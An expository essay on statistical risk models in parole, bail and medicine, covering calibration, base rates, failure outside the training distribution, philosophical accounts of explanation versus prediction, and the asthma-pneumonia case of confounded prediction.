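# Prediction without understanding: risk models and failure outside the training distribution

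## How a risk model turns past cases into a score

A risk model is a formula or computer program that uses recorded facts about a case, such as a person's age, past arrests or blood pressure, to calculate a risk score, a number for how likely a stated outcome is. Developers build the model from past cases whose outcomes they know, and other people apply it to new cases whose outcomes nobody knows yet. American judges consult risk scores when setting bail and sentencing, and parole boards consult them when deciding whom to release. Hospitals run risk models inside their records systems, where a high score can alert staff to possible sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection), for example. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) found that 71% of US hospitals had predictive models in those systems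 in 2024.

A risk model can predict who will be rearrested or fall ill without anyone knowing why. What the score leaves unexplained and what happens when new cases differ from the old ones both depend on how developers turn past records into a score.

### Counting points

The oldest method needs only a pencil. In 1928 the sociologist Ernest Burgess published a study of 3,000 people paroled from three Illinois prisons, and Schuessler (1955), in *Parole Prediction*, describes the procedure. Burgess sorted the parolees by 21 facts in their files, among them type of offence, number of associates and nationality, and worked out how often the people in each category had violated parole. Any category with a violation rate below the overall rate earned one point. Each man's points added up to a score, and Burgess then tabulated how the men at each score had fared:

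| Points | Men | Violated parole |
|---|---|---|
| 16–21 | 68 | 1.5% |
| 14–15 | 140 | 2.2% |
| 13 | 91 | 8.8% |
| 12 | 106 | 15.1% |
| 11 | 110 | 22.7% |
| 10 | 88 | 34.1% |
| 7–9 | 287 | 43.9% |
| 5–6 | 85 | 67.1% |
| 2–4 | 25 | 76.0% |

To score a new candidate for parole, an official counts the candidate's points and looks up the violation rate among past parolees with the same total. A higher score means lower risk, unlike in most later tools. Burgess needed no theory of crime to decide what earned a point. Candidates got a point for their nationality if past parolees of that nationality had violated parole less often than average, whatever the reason.

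Courts still use checklists built on the same principle. The Public Safety Assessment, or PSA, gives American judges scores for people awaiting trial. According to the Laura and John Arnold Foundation's *Public Safety Assessment* (2016), researchers went through 1.5 million past cases from about 300 jurisdictions and picked out the nine facts that best predicted trouble. Four of them count towards the score for failing to appear in court. In *Mapping Pretrial Risk*, an online version of the checklist, a missed hearing in the past two years adds up to four points, while an older missed hearing, a pending charge and a prior conviction add one each. So a defendant with a pending charge and an old conviction but no missed hearings gets two points out of seven. *How the PSA Works*, a guide from the pretrial reform project APPR, explains that the points reflect how strongly each fact was associated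 with the outcome, and that a conversion table turns the total into a score from 1 to 6. The four items don't distinguish a person who fled from one who had no way of getting to the courthouse.

Developers attach a recorded outcome, called a *label*, to each old case. For the PSA's attendance score, the label is a missed hearing that led the court to issue a warrant or something similar. For its new-arrest score, the label is any arrest during release, including an arrest by citation. A model predicts its label, which may differ from the outcome people care about. Arrest records, for example, omit crimes that never led to an arrest and include arrests of people who did nothing. The phrase "risk of reoffending" also has no fixed meaning. *The predictive performance of criminal risk assessment tools used at sentencing* (Fazel, Burghart and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 36 validation studies in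 which, depending on the study, the phrase meant the risk of a new arrest, a new charge, a new conviction or a return to prison.

### Letting a computer set the weights

Burgess gave every item the same weight, and critics objected almost at once. But when George Vold compared weighted and unweighted scores for Minnesota parolees in 1931, both ranked people in nearly the same order, with a correlation of 0.92.

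*FasterRisk* (2022) describes two traditional ways to choose the points. Experts can pick them by judgement and then check them against data. A panel did this for CHADS₂, a stroke checklist that *Learning Optimized Risk Scores* (Ustun and Rudin, 2016) uses as its example. CHADS₂ gives one point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and an age of 75 or more, and two for an earlier stroke or near-stroke. The risk rises from 1.9% at zero points to 18.2% at six. Alternatively, a statistician can let a computer find the weights and then round them to whole numbers.

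The computer's part goes as follows. Each old case comes as a row of facts, x₁ to x_d, plus its label. The model multiplies each fact by a weight and adds everything up:

s = w₀ + w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d

A second formula squeezes the sum into a probability between 0 and 1:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

Fitting means searching for the weights whose probabilities best match the labels. The match is usually measured by giving each case a penalty of −log p if the outcome happened and −log(1 − p) if it did not, where p is the predicted probability. If the outcome happened, a forecast of 90% gets a penalty of 0.11 and a forecast of 10% gets 2.30. The computer adjusts the weights to make the total penalty over all the old cases as small as it can. This is called logistic regression. Ustun and Rudin's method minimises the same penalty but allows only small whole-number weights, so it produces a checklist directly.

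The resulting checklist depends heavily on which records are used to build it. *In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning* (2020) reports two three-line checklists, built by the same method from different records, for predicting rearrest or similar outcomes within two years. In Broward County, Florida, a person gets one point for being 31 or younger, one for having four or more earlier misdemeanour charges, and one for any charge in the last three years. In Kentucky, a person gets one point for having at least two prior arrests, another for at least three, and another for at least five. The checklists share no item. Some of the difference may reflect which facts each set of records contains, but neither list seems to identify what makes people reoffend in general.

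More flexible models, such as neural networks, replace the weighted sum with a far more complicated formula that can have millions of adjustable numbers. Training still uses labeled past cases and searches for numbers that make the penalty small, but people no longer need to decide in advance which facts count. Researchers have trained one such model, too complicated to write out as a list of points, to detect atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, from heart tracings taken while the heart was beating normally.

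### Testing on cases held back

A model with enough adjustable weights can reproduce the outcomes of its own training cases, including those due to chance. This is called overfitting. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) describes how an overfitted model ranks new patients less accurately and gives risk estimates that are too extreme (too high for high-risk patients and too low for low-risk patients). Developers therefore hold back a random share of the old cases, fit the model on the rest, and compare its predictions with the held-back labels.

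Testing a model on held-back cases measures how well it predicts for cases like those it was trained on. Because the cases are split at random, both groups come from the same courts or wards and the same years, and were recorded in the same way. The joint pattern of inputs and outcomes behind them is the *training distribution*. The standard assumption, which Ustun and Rudin also make, is that every case is an independent draw from a single distribution. The random split ensures that held-back cases meet this assumption, but next year's patients or another state's defendants meet it only if nothing relevant has changed, and held-back cases can't show whether it has. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) therefore distinguishes internal validation, on data from the same population, from *external validation*,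 on people from a different place, period or setting.

Early parole researchers got different results when they compared cases within one sample and when they scored later releases. Vold split his 1,192 Minnesota cases at random and found that violation rates at each score differed somewhat between the halves, as one would expect by chance. Barkev Sanders built a table from 5,683 federal prisoners released in the year to June 1934, in which violation rates moved steadily with the score. He then scored 2,838 people released in the following six months, and their violation rates followed no regular pattern. Schuessler allowed that chance might explain this result, but also took it as a warning that items which rank people reliably in one period may fail to do so in the next.

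### What a flag is worth

Suppose a model screens 1,000 people, of whom 100 will have the outcome. The *base rate*, the share of the population that has the outcome, is then 10%. Staff flag everyone whose score exceeds a threshold. They flag 60% of the people who will have the outcome and correctly clear 90% of those who will not.

| | Outcome occurs | Outcome does not occur | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
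| Flagged | 60 | 90 | 150 |
| Not flagged | 40 | 810 | 850 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Of the 150 flagged people, 60 go on to have the outcome. That share, 40%, is the *positive predictive value*. Most of the flags are false, even though the model clears nine in ten of the people who don't have the outcome, because those people far outnumber the ones who do. A flagged person is still four times as likely as the average person to have the outcome, but a judge who reads "high risk" as "will probably reoffend" would be wrong more often than right.

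The numbers in this example are close to those of real tools. *Evidence-based sentencing and scientific evidence* (Martínez-Garay, 2023) cites a meta-analysis of 73 studies and more than 24,000 people, in which tools for predicting violence had an average positive predictive value of 41%. For sexual reoffending the figure was 23%. Whether such values are acceptable depends on what happens to the people flagged. Ninety needless blood tests are worth doing to get sixty early diagnoses, but ninety needless stays in jail are much harder to justify.

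The positive predictive value depends in large part on the base rate. If the model's two success rates stay the same but the base rate falls to 2%, 12 flags are correct and 98 are false alarms, a positive predictive value of about 11%. If the base rate rises to 30%, the positive predictive value is 72%.

Accuracy, the share of all predictions that turn out right, is a poor guide here. The model classifies 870 of 1,000 people correctly, but a rule that flags nobody classifies 900 correctly. In 1949, Lloyd Ohlin and Otis Dudley Duncan made a similar comparison, checking each parole table against a single prediction for everyone based on the overall violation rate. Across 22 published tables, the average reduction in error was only 16%.

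### Good ranking, wrong numbers

Researchers usually report *discrimination*, which is how well the scores rank cases. The standard measure is the AUC, short for "area under the curve", which does not depend on any one threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen person who had the outcome has a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not, with ties counting as half. Random scoring gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Burgess's table has an AUC of about 0.79, but this overstates how well it would rank new cases, because he derived the points from the same men. In the 1,000-person example, the flag alone, treated as a score with two values, has an AUC of 0.75. Martínez-Garay notes that 0.75 is conventionally considered high. The flag's positive predictive value in this example is still only 40%.

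The AUC depends only on the order of the scores. A model is *calibrated* if its scores match how often the outcome occurs, so about 30% of the cases scored 30% should turn out to have it. In the example, a calibrated model would give each flagged person a risk of 40% and everyone else 4.7% (40 out of 850). Doubling both figures, to 80% and 9.4%, would leave the ranking and the AUC of 0.75 unchanged, but the model would then forecast 200 outcomes where 100 occur. A model that gives all 1,000 people a risk of 10% is calibrated, but it doesn't distinguish people at higher risk from those at lower risk.

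Van Calster, Collins and colleagues illustrate this further with ADNEX, a model that estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Its AUC was 0.91 in a test on 894 women, and surgeons often recommend more extensive surgery when the estimated chance is at least 10%. Dividing all the model's probabilities by 100 would leave the AUC at 0.91, but no woman's estimate would reach 10%.

Milder versions of that mistake reach patients. Two British models for the ten-year risk of heart disease, QRISK2 and NICE Framingham, had almost identical AUCs, 0.771 and 0.776, in a test on 2 million people. QRISK2 was well calibrated, but NICE Framingham, despite its slightly higher AUC, overestimated risk. If treatment started at a predicted risk of 20%, QRISK2 would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74, and NICE Framingham would select 206.

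Studies of risk models often don't report calibration, which is hard to excuse given its importance. *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice*, a review of risk models in heart surgery, describes it as the measure that studies of machine-learning models in medicine most often leave out. Reporting is no better in criminal justice, where only two of the 36 studies that Fazel and colleagues reviewed included it, both for Static-99, a tool for predicting sexual reoffending. In the larger of the two, with 17,455 men, the tool predicted 1.9 times as many reoffenders as there were.

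A model's calibration can also worsen after it goes into use. In 1938, Illinois sociologists produced a new parole table based on people paroled between 1925 and 1935. When Michael Hakeem checked it against 1,108 people paroled in 1939 and 1940, violations had fallen at every score, by about 13 percent on average, so the table predicted too many even among the best risks. Ohlin found the same decline among 8,013 later parolees. He also found that each year's first-year violations had a steady relationship to the five-year total, so officials could use a year of new outcomes to correct the table annually without knowing why violations had fallen. Schuessler reports that the corrected table predicted violation rates reasonably well but was not guaranteed to predict individual cases better than the overall rate did.

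## How understanding differs from accurate prediction

Ohlin improved the Illinois parole table's forecasts by correcting it with each year's new outcomes, without learning why violations had fallen. It seems he could predict violations but not explain them. The leading philosophical account of explanation in the mid-twentieth century hardly allowed for that distinction.

### The symmetry thesis

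Hempel and Oppenheim (1948) begin *Studies in the Logic of Explanation* with a thermometer plunged into hot water. The mercury drops briefly before it rises. The glass warms first and expands, which leaves more room for the mercury. Then the heat reaches the mercury, which expands more than glass does. In full, this explanation is an argument whose premises are particular facts (the tube is glass, the water is hot) and general laws about how materials expand. Hempel and Oppenheim require that the conclusion follow from the premises, that the laws be needed to derive it, and that the premises be testable and true.

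Anyone who knew the premises beforehand could have used the same argument to predict the drop. Hempel and Oppenheim concluded that explanation and prediction have the same logical form, and that the difference between them "is of a pragmatic character". In explanation, people know about the event and look for premises, while in prediction they have the premises and derive the event. Philosophers call this the symmetry thesis. By this demanding standard, a burst tyre doesn't fully explain why a speeding car overturned, since nobody could have predicted the accident from the burst tyre alone.

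In *Aspects of Scientific Explanation* (1965), Hempel distinguished the claim that every adequate explanation could have served as a prediction from the claim that every adequate prediction could serve as an explanation. He defended the first but left the second open. If the second is true, a good enough risk score already explains the rearrest or infection it forecasts.

Hempel also extended the account to laws that hold in only some cases. Penicillin clears up most streptococcus infections, so the drug can explain one patient's quick recovery. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation*, such an explanation has to make the outcome highly probable. A flag with a positive predictive value of 40% would not meet this requirement, even for the people who went on to have the outcome.

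### Predictions that don't explain

A sharp fall in a barometer's reading is a good sign of a storm. Suppose a storm always follows. Salmon notes in *The Second Decade (1958-67)* that the inference from reading to storm then fits Hempel and Oppenheim's model of explanation. But the reading doesn't explain the storm, because atmospheric conditions cause both. Even a perfectly reliable predictor may only share a cause with the outcome it predicts.

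Hempel discussed a medical version. Koplik spots, small whitish spots inside the cheeks, are an early symptom of measles. A doctor who sees them can predict a fever, but the spots don't cause it. Hempel's tentative reply was that injecting a little measles virus into the cheek might produce the spots without the full disease, in which case "measles always follows the spots" is not a genuine law. This reply depends on what would happen if somebody produced the spots artificially, and records of ordinary patients don't contain that information, however many there are.

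The flagpole example concerns direction. A pole of height h on level ground, with the sun at an angle θ above the horizon, casts a shadow of length

s = h / tan θ

When the sun is 45 degrees above the horizon, a ten-metre pole casts a ten-metre shadow. A surveyor who knows the sun's angle can calculate the shadow's length from the pole's height, or the height from the shadow. But the shadow doesn't explain the height, because explanation runs from cause to effect. A risk model can likewise predict a disease from one of its consequences without explaining it.

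A correct prediction can also rest on something irrelevant. In one of Salmon's examples, John Jones regularly takes his wife's birth-control pills and does not become pregnant. Men who take these pills don't get pregnant, so anyone who relies on this generalisation will predict Jones's case correctly, even though the pills have no effect on the outcome. Salmon concluded that an irrelevant premise ruins an explanation, although it does no harm to an argument.

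Hempel's closest example to a risk model is a coin. A long record of tosses is a good basis for predicting the share of heads in later tosses, but it doesn't explain that share. Burgess's parole table worked in much the same way. Hempel hesitated here because, on some theories of statistics, such forecasts do rely on a general law that the cases are random draws with stable characteristics. Testing on held-back cases depends on a similar assumption. But even if this assumption counts as a law, it concerns how the cases were sampled and doesn't explain why a particular coin favours heads or why some parolees break the rules.

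### Explanations that don't predict

The philosopher Michael Scriven attacked the other half of the thesis with the example of paresis, a late form of syphilis that damages the brain and occurs only in people whose syphilis has gone untreated. According to Salmon, about 25% of untreated patients develop it, so the best guess for any one of them is that they won't. Yet when a patient does develop paresis, doctors explain it by the untreated syphilis.

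Hempel replied that only people with a ticket can win the Irish sweepstakes, yet buying a ticket doesn't explain why somebody won. A full explanation of paresis would have to include whatever made this patient susceptible. He applied the same idea to skin cancer, which strong ultraviolet radiation causes in some people but not others. If an exposed person develops cancer, the cancer is evidence that the person was sensitive to radiation. Sensitivity and exposure together explain the cancer, and they would also have predicted it if sensitivity could have been tested beforehand.

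Salmon thought the paresis case was a telling objection to the statistical version of the thesis, but not to the original, in which the conclusion follows from the premises with certainty. The disagreement arises partly because the question "Why does this patient have paresis?" is ambiguous. Syphilis explains why this patient has paresis when someone who never had syphilis does not, but it doesn't explain why this patient has it when most other people with untreated syphilis don't. Hempel wanted an explanation of that too.

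Salmon proposed a different rule, under which an explanation lists the factors that change an outcome's probability, even if the outcome remains unlikely. Under this rule, untreated syphilis explains paresis because it raises the chance of paresis from zero to about 25%. But probabilities alone don't identify causes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, if B causes both A and C, the three events can show the same statistical pattern as when A causes B and B causes C. Salmon later gave up trying to define explanation in purely statistical terms.

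Evolution was the other main counterexample. Scriven and the philosopher Stephen Toulmin argued that Darwin's theory explains the origin of species although no biologist uses it to predict new ones. Hempel distinguished the history of evolution from the theory of mutation and natural selection. The history includes the dinosaurs' appearance and extinction but doesn't explain them. The theory might explain their extinction when combined with enough facts about their environment and competitors, and someone with those facts could also have predicted that extinction was at least probable.

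Scientists who study the distant past don't seem to hold themselves to that standard. In *Prediction & explanation in historical natural science*, Cleland found that they often accept hypotheses about particular past events without any successful predictions, and rarely reject them when predictions fail. The predictions are usually too vague to decide the matter. Hempel could answer that these explanations are incomplete. But by that measure most explanations people have are incomplete, and they can still improve understanding a great deal without yielding a usable forecast. A low AUC therefore doesn't prove that a model's developers misunderstand the outcome.

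### Babylonian tables and Ionian theories

Toulmin also found a historical case of forecasting without a theory. *Foresight and Understanding* (1961) contrasts the astronomers of Babylon with the Ionians, Greek thinkers from what is now the Turkish coast. Babylonian scribes recorded events in the sky for centuries. The historian Alexander Jones describes one ancient forecasting method that relied on past phenomena approximately repeating after certain intervals. Lunar eclipses, for example, tend to recur after 223 lunar months, a little over 18 years, so old records show when to watch for the next one. Babylonian astronomers also developed arithmetical rules for calculating the positions of the moon and planets. Neither method required any idea of what the moon was or why it went dark.

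The Ionians had many ideas but made few forecasts. Anaximander thought that the sun and moon were openings in great wheels filled with fire, and that an eclipse happened when an opening became blocked. A century later, Anaxagoras correctly explained that the earth can block the sun's light from reaching the moon, but he couldn't work out the date of the next eclipse from this alone. Toulmin and June Goodfield argue in *The Fabric of the Heavens*, discussed in Science 2.0's *Why Greeks Were Theorists*, that the Babylonians predicted very well without being able to explain why their predictions worked. The Greeks were poor at astronomical prediction for a long time, despite their interest in theory.

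Toulmin concluded that forecasting an event and understanding it are different achievements. The Babylonian example supports him well. The Ionian example is more awkward, because Anaximander's theory of eclipses was false. His explanation may have been satisfying, but anyone who believed it was mistaken about why the moon went dark, so feeling that one understands something is clearly not enough to understand it.

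### What if things had been different?

James Woodward's *Making Things Happen* (2003) offers a more exact test. On his account, an explanation must help answer "what if things had been different" questions about how the outcome would have changed if the factors it cites had been different. The relevant changes are *interventions*, actions that set a variable from outside.

The test sorts the earlier examples correctly. Raising the flagpole by a metre with the sun at 45 degrees lengthens the shadow by a metre, but lengthening the shadow by lowering a lamp doesn't change the pole. Pushing down a barometer's needle doesn't bring a storm, and Jones still won't get pregnant if he stops taking the pills. In each failed explanation, the predictor and the outcome go together only as long as nobody interferes.

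Sailors before Newton could predict the tides from the position and phase of the moon, but they had no way to work out what the tides would do if the moon were closer. Under Newton's theory of gravity, the moon's tide-raising force varies with the inverse cube of its distance, so at half the distance the force would be eight times as strong. Although nobody can move the moon, the theory shows how the tides depend on their cause.

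Understanding here means knowing why something happens well enough to say what would happen if conditions were different. It comes in degrees. Someone who knows that a switch controls a lamp can answer one such question. An electrician can answer many more, including what would happen if the wire broke, because they also know the *mechanism*, the causal process that connects the switch to the light.

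A model can reproduce an outcome without containing the mechanism that produces it. In *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling*, Zhao, Pham and Vincent (2026) repeat the philosopher Carl Craver's example that two sticks marked with logarithmic scales can multiply numbers, though most people don't multiply that way. The sticks would be a good guide to a careful person's answer to 30 times 40, but not to the mistakes the same person makes when tired. Zhao and colleagues argue that such a model can't be used to test untried scenarios, because it lacks the relevant causal structure. They accept that checking predictions against outcomes may be enough when the relevant conditions can be tested.

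### Skill, knowledge and truth

Philosophers disagree about what understanding requires. Henk de Regt argues in *Understanding Scientific Understanding* (2017) that it mainly requires skill. In his view, scientists understand a phenomenon when they can explain it with a theory they find intelligible, meaning one they know how to use. One sign of intelligibility is that they can see roughly what follows from the theory without exact calculation. For example, heating a gas in a sealed container makes its molecules move faster, so they hit the walls harder and more often, and the pressure rises. A student who can recite the gas equations but can't reason like this doesn't find the theory intelligible.

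In *No Understanding Without Explanation* (2013), Michael Strevens holds that a person understands a phenomenon by grasping a correct explanation of it. Kareem Khalifa's *Understanding, Explanation, and Scientific Knowledge* (2017) takes the related view that understanding improves as a person learns more of the correct explanations and how they fit together, and as that knowledge comes closer to what scientists would have. Khalifa accepts that understanding involves skill, but thinks it is mostly the ordinary skill needed to know an explanation.

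The accounts disagree about whether false theories can give understanding. Eighteenth-century chemists explained burning as the release of a substance called phlogiston. They reasoned skilfully with the theory and used it to connect burning with the rusting of metals. De Regt allows that such a theory can give understanding. On Strevens's view, the chemists did not understand burning, because phlogiston does not exist. Hempel and Oppenheim had similarly required an explanation's premises to be true. If good evidence were enough, an explanation could be correct in one century and stop being correct in the next, whereas people normally say that later evidence showed it had never been correct.

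Science relies on some statements that scientists know to be false. The ideal gas law treats molecules as points that don't attract one another, and no real gas is like that. In *True Enough* (2017), Catherine Elgin calls such idealisations "felicitous falsehoods" and argues that they contribute to understanding because they bring out features that real gases share with the imaginary one. On this view, an understanding can include false statements, as much of physicists' understanding does.

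Strevens replies that when physicists ignore the size of molecules, they convey that size makes almost no difference to the behaviour they are explaining. This is true for a thin gas, but not for a vapour about to condense, where the ideal gas law fails. Elgin doubts that the benefit of an idealisation always reduces to true statements like this. Still, both expect the idealisation to get something right about the real gas, and both can reject Anaximander's wheels. The gas example also shows why accuracy and understanding can vary separately. A deliberately simplified model may reveal what an outcome depends on even when a model with more accurate numbers does not.

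### An oracle for every experiment

How much would be missing if the predictions were perfect? The physicist David Deutsch considers this in *The Fabric of Reality* (1997). Imagine that visitors from another planet leave behind an oracle, a machine that correctly predicts the result of any experiment but never explains it. If prediction were all that science provided, nobody would need theories any more. Deutsch's argument against this has roughly five steps:

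1. The oracle predicts the outcome of any experiment that someone describes to it.
2. It supplies nothing else, so its users must come up with the experiments.
3. To build a spaceship, they must therefore bring it a design. It can predict that the ship will explode on take-off, but not how to prevent the explosion.
4. To improve the design they have to understand how the ship is supposed to work and what might make it explode.
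5. So the oracle would replace laboratories and test flights, but not theories.

The first two steps describe the machine, and the third follows from them. The fourth is open to question. If the ship has 100 parts and each part comes in ten versions, there are 10^100 possible designs, too many to try. But the users could ask about all 900 designs that differ from the current one in a single part, keep the best, and repeat. They might reach a working ship without understanding it. The method gets stuck if several parts have to change together before anything improves, and then an idea of how the ship works would help. How much theory the users need depends on the problem, and Deutsch's argument doesn't show that they always need it.

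Woodward's test raises another difficulty, because the oracle predicts experiments and many experiments are interventions. Its users could ask what would happen with a thicker fuel line, a cooler engine or a lighter hull, and work out from the answers what causes the explosion. Deutsch could accept this. He points out that nature is already such an oracle, since people can learn the result of any experiment they manage to carry out, but scientists still have to devise the explanations.

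Deutsch also holds that a good explanation should be hard to vary, meaning that changing a detail spoils it. *Inductive Models for Artificial Intelligence Systems are Insufficient without Good Explanations* (Habaraduwa, 2024) illustrates this with a Greek myth in which the seasons result from the goddess Demeter and her daughter's marriage contract with Hades. The myth is easy to vary, because another god or another contract would explain the seasons just as well.

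The thought experiment shows that having correct predictions is different from understanding them, even if the predictions can be used to gain that understanding. A risk model offers much less than the oracle. It forecasts outcomes for cases like those in its records, and its users can't assume that it also predicts the results of experiments.

### The case for naked prediction

The difference between understanding and accurate prediction may be real but unimportant. Hooker and Hooker (2018), a statistician and a philosopher, take this possibility seriously in *Machine Learning and the Future of Realism*. They use the phrase "naked prediction" for numbers that come with no account of what exists or how it works. Machine learning can often predict what a system will do even when the system is too complex, or the data about it too vast, for anyone to produce an interpretable theory. This raises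 the question of whether prediction could be the only aim of science. Anyone who wants science to have a further aim must then show that it adds something valuable beyond prediction.

Several accounts of what understanding adds to accurate prediction are weak. One is that theories are simpler, but a scientist who only predicts avoids all commitments about unseen things, which is also a kind of simplicity. Another is that theories are more efficient, since physicists can apply the force that holds our solar system together to another one. A defender of prediction alone answers that the relation between inputs and outputs in that other system would be enough for any practical purpose. A third is that theories describe what is possible and necessary, but the defender replies that this makes prediction easier for human beings without being essential to it.

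These replies share the weakness of assuming that somebody can obtain the right relation between inputs and outputs wherever it is needed. A court that adopts a risk score from another state usually has no outcome data yet for its own defendants under that score. Hooker and Hooker raise a related problem. They suspect, but don't claim to have proved, that learning algorithms may be unable to capture abrupt changes in how a system behaves. Habaraduwa goes further, arguing that only good explanations reach beyond the kinds of cases already observed, as when astronomers predict the death of the sun. But that example is a success chosen in hindsight, and Anaximander also had an explanation. The claim that understanding generally makes predictions more reliable in new settings needs separate evidence.

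Hooker and Hooker defend interpretable theories mainly because knowing what the world is like has value in itself, rather than because such theories are useful. Although that is a respectable reason to do physics, it is a weak reason to prefer one sepsis alarm to another. A hospital that wants understanding from its risk models would need to say what patients gain from it.

### When the wrong model predicts better

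The statistician Leo Breiman, whom Hooker and Hooker cite in connection with the idea that science can do without theory, held a milder position. *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures* (2001) describes two cultures in statistics. In the data-modelling culture, statisticians assume a formula for how nature turns inputs into outcomes, estimate its weights and draw conclusions from them. In the algorithmic culture, they treat the process as unknown and look for any procedure that predicts new cases well. Breiman thought that nearly all statisticians belonged to the first culture and that this had led them to many doubtful conclusions about how nature works.

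Breiman pointed out that very different formulas can fit the same data about equally well. If a researcher wants the best five predictors out of 30, there are 142,506 possible sets. Several may have almost the same error but imply quite different explanations of which factors matter, so a good fit can't show which explanation is true. Breiman still wanted to learn how inputs relate to outcomes, and he expected more accurate models to provide more reliable information about that.

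Galit Shmueli's *To Explain or to Predict?* (2010) shows why that expectation can fail. When a model predicts a quantity, its average squared error on new cases has three parts:

expected error = noise + bias² + variance

Noise is variation that no model could predict from the inputs. Bias is error from using the wrong formula, and variance is error from estimating the formula's weights from a limited sample. A researcher who wants to explain an outcome tries to remove the bias by finding the right formula. For prediction, only the total error matters, and a wrong formula with fewer weights to estimate can have a smaller total error than the right one.

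Suppose an outcome has two causes, measured on scales with a standard deviation of 1. A one-unit increase in the first cause raises the outcome by 1, and a one-unit increase in the second raises it by 0.5. The causes have a correlation of 0.9, and the noise has a variance of 100. With 100 training cases, the errors are roughly as follows:

| Source of error | Model with both causes | Model with the first cause only |
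|---|---|---|
| Noise | 100 | 100 |
| Bias² | 0 | 0.05 |
| Variance | 2 | 1 |
| Total | 102 | 101.05 |

The model that leaves out a real cause predicts slightly better than the correct model, which overtakes it only at about 2,100 cases. The included cause provides most of the information in the omitted one, and the smaller model has one fewer weight to estimate. Shmueli lists the conditions that favour the wrong model: noisy data, a small sample, a weak effect for the omitted cause and a strong correlation between the causes. None of these is unusual in records about patients or defendants.

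As Zhao and colleagues note, a predictive model may use variables with little or no causal connection to the outcome. A barometer reading, for example, is a good input for a weather forecast. Problems arise when someone treats the model's weights as causal effects. In the example, the better-predicting model gives the first cause a weight of about 1.45, though its true effect is 1, because that cause also stands in for the missing second one. Someone who raised the first cause while the second stayed the same would get about two-thirds of the change they would expect from the weight, and a test on held-back cases would not reveal this.

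## Predicting an outcome versus predicting what an action will do

A low barometer reading predicts a storm without causing it. Statisticians write the chance of a storm on a day when the needle happens to be low as

P(storm | needle low)

For the chance of a storm when somebody forces the needle down, they use a notation that the computer scientist Judea Pearl made popular:

P(storm | do(needle low))

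If storms follow 80% of low readings and occur on 10% of days overall, the first probability is 80% and the second is the overall 10%.

A risk model fitted to past cases estimates the probability of an outcome given a person's observed features. According to *Everything Is Prediction*, a paper on machine learning and statistics, estimating the probability of an outcome if someone takes a particular action requires further assumptions, such as those an experiment's design can justify, however accurate the model's predictions are. Judges and doctors often need a combination of the two. They observe a person's features and want to know what will happen if they take a certain action, as in P(death | this patient's features, do(send home)).

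### Umbrellas and rain dances

Some decisions need only a forecast. *Prediction Policy Problems* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2015) compares two decisions about rain. Someone who sees clouds and wonders whether to take an umbrella to work needs to know only how likely rain is, because carrying the umbrella has no effect on the weather. Someone who faces a drought and wonders whether to pay for a rain dance needs to know whether the dance would cause rain.

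Let X₀ be the action, Y the outcome and π the payoff. A small change in the action changes the payoff by

dπ/dX₀ = ∂π/∂X₀ + (∂π/∂Y)(∂Y/∂X₀)

The first term is the action's direct benefit. Its size depends on the outcome, since an umbrella is useless on a dry day, so estimating it requires predicting Y. The second term is the benefit from changing the outcome, and estimating it requires causal knowledge. The second term is zero for the umbrella, and the first is zero for the rain dance. Most actions involve both terms, and Kleinberg and colleagues accept that choosing an action generally means solving both problems.

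Their main example of an umbrella-like decision is hip and knee replacement. Recovery takes months, so a patient who dies within the year goes through the operation for little benefit. They trained a model on 65,395 Medicare patients who had the surgery in 2010 and tested it on another 32,695. Overall, 4.2% of patients died between one and twelve months after surgery, but among the 1% with the highest predicted risk, about 44% did. A surgeon could use these scores to advise against an operation without knowing why the patient was likely to die.

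Even this example relies on the causal assumptions that surgery relieves pain and does not itself affect how long patients live. Kleinberg and colleagues left out deaths in the first month because complications of the operation might have caused them. They also checked whether the patients with the highest predicted risk had the most to gain from surgery, and found that signs of need, such as doctor visits for joint pain, varied little with predicted risk.

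They also class bail as a prediction problem, because the decision to detain someone depends on how likely that person is to commit a crime. This works if the model predicts what the defendant would do if released. But judges can also order supervision or have the court send reminders, and these are closer to rain dances, since they are worth using only if they change what defendants do. *Reimagining the machine learning life cycle to improve educational outcomes of students* similarly criticises the clean division for leaving out the step from a prediction to an intervention. A school that knows which pupils are likely to drop out still has to find a way to keep them enrolled.

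### Asthma and pneumonia

In the mid-1990s, a large project at several institutions tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die. The predictions were meant to help doctors admit high-risk patients to hospital and treat low-risk patients at home, which is cheaper and, for those patients, safer. Gregory Cooper and colleagues published an evaluation in 1997.

In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) recount that neural networks were the most accurate models for predicting which pneumonia patients would die. On one dataset, the networks had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. A third method produced rules that people could read, and one rule was that pneumonia patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying than those without it.

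The pattern in the records was real. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that these patients died less often than those without asthma. Caruana (2017), in *Transparent ML*, adds that people with asthma also tend to seek care sooner.

Suppose 5% of asthma patients die with intensive care, 20% would die without it, and 10% of other patients die. A model that fits the records perfectly gives asthma patients a risk of 5%, half that of everyone else. This is the correct value of P(death | asthma) under the intensive care they received. But a hospital deciding whom to send home needs P(death | asthma, do(send home)), which is 20%. If it discharges 1,000 "low-risk" asthma patients, deaths among them rise from 50 to 200.

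Testing the model on held-back cases would not reveal the problem, because about 50 of every 1,000 asthma patients in those cases would have died, just as the model predicts. More records would not help either if all the asthma patients in them had received intensive care. If doctors had sent a few home, they would probably have chosen the mildest cases, and the death rate among those patients would be a poor guide to the rest.

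The researchers knew several ways to remove the asthma pattern, such as dropping asthma from the inputs or retraining without asthma patients, but neither would give the right answer. In the invented example, if one patient in ten has asthma, a model with no information about asthma predicts a risk of 9.5% for everybody, less than half the 20% risk that asthma patients would face at home. The 20% figure has to come from a source other than these records.

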